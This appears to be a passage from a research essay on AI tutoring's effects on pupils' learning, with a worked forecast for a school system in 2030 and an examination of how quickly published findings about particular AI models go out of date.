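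Better models should improve tutoring, though perhaps not by much in subjects that models have already mastered. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study, argues that AI can write effective help wherever it scores highly on tests. By that reasoning, AI can now tutor competently in many more subjects than it could then. But once a model can solve everything in a textbook, learning to solve harder problems won't make it better at teaching that textbook. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no significant difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 in how much students learned, and suggests that the tasks rarely needed the stronger model. A real difference could have been too small to detect, and both models are now old.

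Tutors noticed weaknesses in LearnLM that had little to do with mathematics. It misjudged when pupils were losing patience, which a more capable model might do better. It also couldn't greet returning pupils as people it had helped before, because its instructions contained nothing about past sessions. The developers could have fixed this second problem without changing the model.

Pupils are also bad at judging how much they have learned. *The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) describes an experiment in which students in demanding classes thought they were learning less when they were learning more. A clearer and friendlier model could strengthen this illusion, because following a good explanation feels much like being able to produce one. Brcic and Frljic would keep AI out of a pupil's first attempt at a hard problem and out of the final test, but allow it in between for hints and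 practice. This approach depends on how AI is used, and it would work with a weak model or a strong one.

Good tutor design has limits. GPT Tutor worked by withholding answers, but by 2030 a pupil who finds that annoying can get the answer from another chatbot in seconds. Whether the pupil does so depends on incentives. If homework counts towards a grade and nobody watches, copying helps the pupil's grade immediately, and the pupil only does worse months later, in an exam. Improving the tutor doesn't change these incentives, and more capable chatbots also make copying harder to detect.

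The gap between how well pupils perform with AI and how much they have learned when it is taken away should therefore outlast today's models, because it depends on who does the thinking. The difference between a tool that prompts pupils and one that answers for them should also last, at least where pupils can't easily switch between the two. The particular numbers are much less likely to hold, so the 17% loss and the 5.5-point lead over human tutors shouldn't be used as estimates for 2030.

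### A school system in 2030

These results can still support a rough forecast. Take an invented school system with pupils aged 12 to 18. The question is how AI will have changed their average score on exams without AI in June 2030, compared with a world that never had chatbots. The forecast needs five assumptions:

1. Every pupil can use a capable chatbot at home. This is nearly true already. In PISA 2025, 86% of pupils in OECD countries had used one for at least some schoolwork. In the United States, 54% of teenagers told the Pew Research Center that they had done so, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). In 2024 the figure was 26%, though that question covered only ChatGPT.
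2. Some pupils hand over most of their homework, some use a well-designed tutor as its designers intended, and AI makes no difference to the rest.
3. Handing over homework costs a pupil 0.30 SD. This is somewhat more than the 20-point gap in PISA (about 0.2 SD) and much less than the Chinese loss in mathematics (0.84 SD).
4. The tutor adds 0.16 SD. This is half the gain at the 19 universities, because schoolchildren are probably less motivated and a scheme usually works less well when it spreads beyond volunteers.
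5. The exams cover the same material and are equally hard in both worlds.

The average effect is then:

effect = share tutored × gain − share handing over × loss

The table varies the assumptions. The shares are guesses, and the first row roughly continues the habits of 2025.

| Case | Hand over homework | Loss | Use tutor as intended | Gain | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habits of 2025 continue | 70% | 0.30 | 10% | 0.16 | −0.19 SD |
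| The same, with a tutor twice as good | 70% | 0.30 | 10% | 0.32 | −0.18 SD |
| The same, with the Chinese loss | 70% | 0.84 | 10% | 0.16 | −0.57 SD |
| Homework moves to supervised hours at school | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.16 | +0.04 SD |
| The same, with a tutor twice as good | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.32 | +0.13 SD |
| Supervised hours, with the Chinese loss | 20% | 0.84 | 60% | 0.16 | −0.07 SD |

The net effect on learning changes sign when the school system changes how pupils do homework. Making the tutor twice as good helps very little when only a tenth of pupils use it, but adds about 0.10 SD when most do. With the assumed gain and loss, nearly two pupils must use the tutor properly for every one who hands homework over to AI, or the losses outweigh the gains.

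Even 10% may be too high for the tutor. Riley recalls an earlier finding that the measured benefits of educational software often apply only to the 5% of pupils who use it as intended.

More capable AI could also change both shares at once. In the row with supervised hours and the better tutor, the effect is +0.13 SD. If the same improvement in AI made copying so easy that half of pupils had AI do their homework and the other half used the tutor, the effect would fall to +0.01 SD, and the gain from a tutor twice as good would disappear.

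The forecast also depends on how likely schools are to move homework into supervised hours. Schools took about two decades to accept pocket calculators, but the problem with homework is much more visible. If there is a 60% chance that the habits of 2025 continue and a 40% chance that schools move homework, the expected effect is a loss of about 0.10 SD. This estimate is mildly pessimistic about how fast schools will change, and it doesn't depend on AI tutors being poor.

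Nobody will be able to check that total directly, because almost all pupils will have used AI by 2030, and the few who haven't will be unusual. But the system could test the effect of moving homework by choosing half its schools at random, moving their homework in 2028, and comparing exam results in 2030. The table implies a difference of 0.23 SD between the first and fourth rows. If the measured difference is close to zero, either supervision doesn't stop pupils from handing work to AI or the assumed loss is too large.

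### What trials leave out

A trial compares pupils within a school system that otherwise stays the same. Over several years AI will change the system too, and some of those changes will affect both groups of pupils equally, so comparing the groups won't reveal them.

Assessment is probably the first thing to change. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a 2024 study, advised courses that test factual knowledge to consider returning to supervised exams, and other courses to set homework on the assumption that students will use AI. If only supervised work counts towards a grade, copying homework no longer earns marks, and the share of pupils who do it should fall. But long essays and practical projects are hard to assess in an exam hall. By switching to supervised exams, a school system could raise its exam scores while pupils get worse at work that takes weeks, and exam results alone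 wouldn't reveal the decline.

AI changes teaching as well. Teachers used to be able to see from homework who was struggling. Among the Chinese pupils who used AI and had above-average homework marks, those with higher homework marks did worse in exams, so a teacher who used homework to decide whom to help would have chosen the wrong pupils. AI can also give teachers new information. A few of the university teachers in Li and colleagues' trial read the chat records to see where students were getting stuck. Others noticed that fewer students came to them with questions, which saves teachers time but may weaken a relationship that helps some students persist.

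Schools could use the time AI saves in opposite ways. In the UK trial, 82% of tutors said the most useful thing about LearnLM was that it let them support several pupils at once. A school system could use this to tutor pupils who never had tutoring, or to tutor the same number of pupils with fewer tutors. These choices would have very different effects on learning across the system, even though the trial result would be the same in both cases.

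Schools may also set less homework. Pupils in OECD countries reported spending 11% less time on homework in 2025 than in 2022. Some of the drop could come from pupils finishing faster with AI, and some from teachers assigning less because they no longer see the point. If teachers are assigning less and the homework was useful practice, pupils who never use AI would lose that practice too.

AI's effect on pupils' reasons to study is the hardest to forecast. Exams like the gaokao rank pupils against one another, so pupils and parents may not push for a remedy if everyone loses equally. In China, however, the strongest third of pupils lost 24% and the weakest third 16%, so AI also narrowed the gaps that the entrance exams exist to measure. Some pupils may put in less effort because they expect AI to do the job they wanted, while others may work harder because they expect fewer good jobs. If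 discouragement lowered every pupil's score by 0.10 SD, it would outweigh the small gain from supervised homework forecast for 2030. A trial within that school system would still show a benefit from the tutor, because the discouraged pupils would be in both groups.

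## How quickly do findings about a particular AI model go out of date?

The Turkish trial of AI help with mathematics used GPT-4 in autumn 2023, and three years later it is still among the best evidence on AI in schools. Anyone who uses it to forecast AI's effects in 2030 first has to decide how well its results apply to the AI of 2026.

### How old are the models in published studies?

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026. Iacono found candidates with an AI model's help, then chose studies by hand to cover a wide range of subjects, including medicine, programming and education. Each study had to test at least one named model and give enough information to date it. Model age is the number of days between the release of the newest model in a study and the date the study appeared.

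The median model age was 281 days. The middle half of the studies fell between 75 and 478 days, and the full range was 11 to 939. In 35 of the 40 studies, the developer of at least one model had already released a successor from the same family.

Findings can be about an old model even when they are published quickly. One paper on dental exams appeared three days after its journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. In three preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 15 July 2026, the newest model in each had been released 455 to 722 days earlier. In the studies of tutoring, classroom support and grading, the newest model in each was 446 to 939 days old.

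These figures come from a hand-picked sample, so they can't show how old the models used in AI research generally are. Iacono had no fixed search procedure, coded every study alone, and produced the paper in two days. All 40 studies included an OpenAI model, which may partly reflect how Iacono searched. The ages are also uncertain for products like ChatGPT, because a company can change the model behind the name. A study that relied mostly on an old model but included a new one counts as recent, which makes the ages look lower.

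Larger audits also show that research lags the technology. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched the titles and abstracts of 11,628 medical papers for model names. Among the roughly half they could date, the average age of the models rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

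*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures the delay in capability rather than in days. It compares the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model available at the time of testing, using the capability index ECI. The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Education had the widest gap of the five fields studied, at 12.63 points. But few papers give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the tested models do seem to trail the best available ones, but by an uncertain amount.

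In medicine, the most rigorous studies used some of the oldest models. The median randomised trial appeared 21 months after the release of its newest model, compared with three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this delay mainly to researchers' choice of model. Of the trials they could date, 62% used a model family that its developer had stopped updating. The other 22 trials were no further behind than other kinds of study, but that is a small sample. A trial that started with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and took two years would also be among the 62%, so slow research could still explain much of the delay.

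### What 281 days amounts to

METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, Iacono's median ages correspond to these changes:

| | Studies | Median model age | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 40 | 281 days | 2.6 | About 6 times |
| Journal articles | 25 | 395 days | 3.6 | About 12 times |
| Preprints | 14 | 56 days | 0.5 | About 1.4 times |

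By the time a typical study in the sample appeared, 281 days after the release of the newest model it covered, the best models could complete tasks about six times as long as they could at that release. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the tasks would have been about 2.5 times as long.

We can't correct a finding about an older model by multiplying it by six. If an AI tutor raised exam scores by 0.3 standard deviations, that correction would give 1.8, enough to move an average pupil past 96% of the class, and nothing suggests that a newer model would have so large an effect.

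Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested how much model progress helps people at work by randomly assigning more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models or none. Each year of model progress cut the time participants took on tasks by about 8%, or about 6% over 281 days. Models trained with more computing power did better work on their own, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed flat. Participants could only use a simple text chat, so the experiment probably missed much of what agents can do. Even so, it shows that a large change in what models can do alone may make only a small difference to the people using them.

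### Which findings last?

Iacono distinguishes a model's age from "claim currency", meaning how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the technology has changed. Claims about what AI can do, which model is best and how much AI costs are likely to go out of date quickly. Claims about how people learn, whom they trust and how they organise work may last longer. Claims about patterns of error fall somewhere in between, since a model can keep making the same kind of mistake while its score improves. Iacono hasn't tested this proposal, but two recent papers allow a rough check.

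*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports how well models can tell real photographs of faces from AI-made ones. Adults in their twenties had scored 88.5% on the same kind of test. In June 2026, the best of 14 models scored 87.1%. About four weeks later, the researchers tested five newly released models in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 91.9% over five further runs with different example pictures. A paper written in June claiming that no model could beat young adults at this task would have been out of date within about four weeks, before most journals could have reviewed it.

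The models' weaknesses changed less. The two new leaders still favoured one answer, while people of all ages showed almost no such bias. Fable 5 labelled 23% of real photographs as AI-made. Across all 19 models, changing the example pictures shown before the test still changed about a quarter of the answers. These weaknesses outlasted the June ranking, but one month is a short time for judging whether they will persist. The human scores may also go out of date, because the fake portraits came from image generators of July 2025.

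The second example concerns people working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 SD better than people alone, but 0.35 SD worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Their 2024 review, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found a shortfall of 0.23 SD. The two reviews share almost no studies, so the shortfall has persisted through a large change in the technology.

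This finding could still change as models improve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the 2024 average combined a gain of 0.46 SD for teams in which the person was better at the task than the AI with a loss of 0.54 SD for teams in which the AI was better. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, teams that now benefit from human judgement may start to do worse because of it. The new review also lags behind the technology because it accepts only peer-reviewed papers.

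Both examples fit Iacono's distinction between claims about people and claims about machines, but that distinction is only a rough guide to how long a claim will last. A more useful test is whether a better model would remove the cause of the result. *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein, 2026) similarly advises universities to build reforms around ways of teaching instead of particular AI tools, because a new model doesn't make existing knowledge about student engagement obsolete.

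### When the product changes during the study

Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, distinguish two problems. Evaluation lag is the time between when a technology becomes available and when good evidence about it does. Intervention drift is the change in the product, or in how people use it, during that time. Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein note that a tool introduced in the first week of a semester may behave differently by week 14.

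Even a careful trial can be hard to interpret if the AI model changes partway through. Suppose a school tests an AI tutor for a year, and the company replaces the underlying model after six months. If the tutor raises test scores by 0.1 standard deviations a year with the old model and 0.3 with the new one, the trial's estimate might be about 0.2, which is wrong for both versions.

Harrison and colleagues propose short randomised trials that teachers run in their own classes and repeat as the product changes. They tried this with Medly, an AI tutoring platform for GCSE pupils. The trial covered biology, chemistry and physics, and 929 pupils in Years 9 and 10 (aged 13 to 15) took the first test. A computer then randomly assigned each pupil either to use Medly for about 30 minutes a week or to spend the same time revising the same topic with any other resources. After four weeks the pupils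 took a second test, marked out of 35.

Pupils assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks and the others 11.39, after adjusting for their first test scores. The difference is 0.33 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.48. The estimates were 0.31 SD in physics, 0.32 in chemistry and 0.52 in biology, but chance could explain the differences between subjects.

This is encouraging but preliminary. Nearly 31% of pupils missed the second test (33% of the comparison group and 28% of the Medly group). AI marked the answers and the pupils' own teachers checked them, with no independent marker unaware of which pupils had used Medly. The company also commissioned and paid for the evaluation.

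A four-week trial leaves less time for drift but doesn't rule it out. Teachers returned only six surveys from 39 class trials, and even those six showed different uses of Medly, with two setting it as homework and four using it in lessons. Harrison and colleagues call for evidence that tracks product versions, but their paper gives neither Medly's version number nor the names of the models it runs on. If a second trial finds a different effect, readers won't be able to tell from this paper whether the product had changed.

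### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is for researchers to report exactly which model they used, when, and with what settings. This takes a few lines, but only seven of Iacono's 40 studies identified the version precisely. In medicine, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) reports that eight software-engineering studies identified their model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

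Knowing a model's exact name doesn't guarantee that researchers can still test it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) finished its measurements on 11 June 2026. By a later check on 17 August, the provider had withdrawn ten of the 15 models named in the paper. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model whose files they can download and keep, but schools or employers may use a different one.

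Naming the model and test date in a claim takes almost no effort. Iacono suggests, for example, writing that GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, scored 68%, instead of writing that large language models score 68%. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. A dated claim stops readers from mistaking an old result for a current one, but they still don't know whether the result holds today.

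To learn whether a finding still holds, researchers have to repeat the test on a newer model. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026), for example, repeats a study that relied on three GPT versions due to shut down in 2026, and checks whether the original study's main findings hold for other kinds of model. The need for such work is growing because researchers are abandoning models sooner. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers and measured how long each model's use stayed above half its peak. That period was 23% shorter for each later year of release.

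Reruns can be expensive even without human participants. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) describes a test with 394 tasks, four kinds of feedback and two models, which takes more than 3,000 requests to answer two research questions. Iacono suggests choosing a small set of revealing cases in advance and rerunning only those. This saves money but makes the result less precise. A score of 70% on 40 randomly chosen cases has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Choosing difficult cases instead would make a change easier to spot, but the score would no longer represent the whole test.

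Vaccaro and colleagues use AI agents to find new papers, extract the results and recalculate the averages, which reduces the work of keeping reviews up to date. However, mistakes may go undetected. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

Repeated short trials give fresher evidence about learning, but they can't show whether pupils remember anything a year later. They are also too small to detect modest improvements in a product. If two trials were as precise as the Medly one, their results would have to differ by about 0.21 SD to be statistically distinguishable at the usual 95% confidence level. To distinguish an effect of 0.33 SD from one of 0.43 SD, each trial would need at least 2,900 pupils instead of 644. A company that pays for many small trials could also publicise only the favourable results, unless it publicly registers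 each trial beforehand.

Researchers can also record their predictions before seeing the results. Gringras and Salahshoor registered a prediction that papers with negative conclusions about AI would have used models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions. The data didn't support it. Because the prediction was public, they couldn't leave it out unnoticed, and readers now have a reason not to assume that bad results for AI come mainly from weak models.

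Registration makes it harder to adapt to new technology. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to have one AI model read the papers, then switched to another that cost about 7% as much and had to report the change as a departure from their plan.

Recording a forecast is easy, but the later test needs funding. A team that has tested an AI tutor could write down a 70% chance that the tutor's effect will stay above 0.2 SD with the company's next model, then repeat the trial. If many teams did this for different kinds of findings, we could check whether claims about people last longer than claims about what AI can do.
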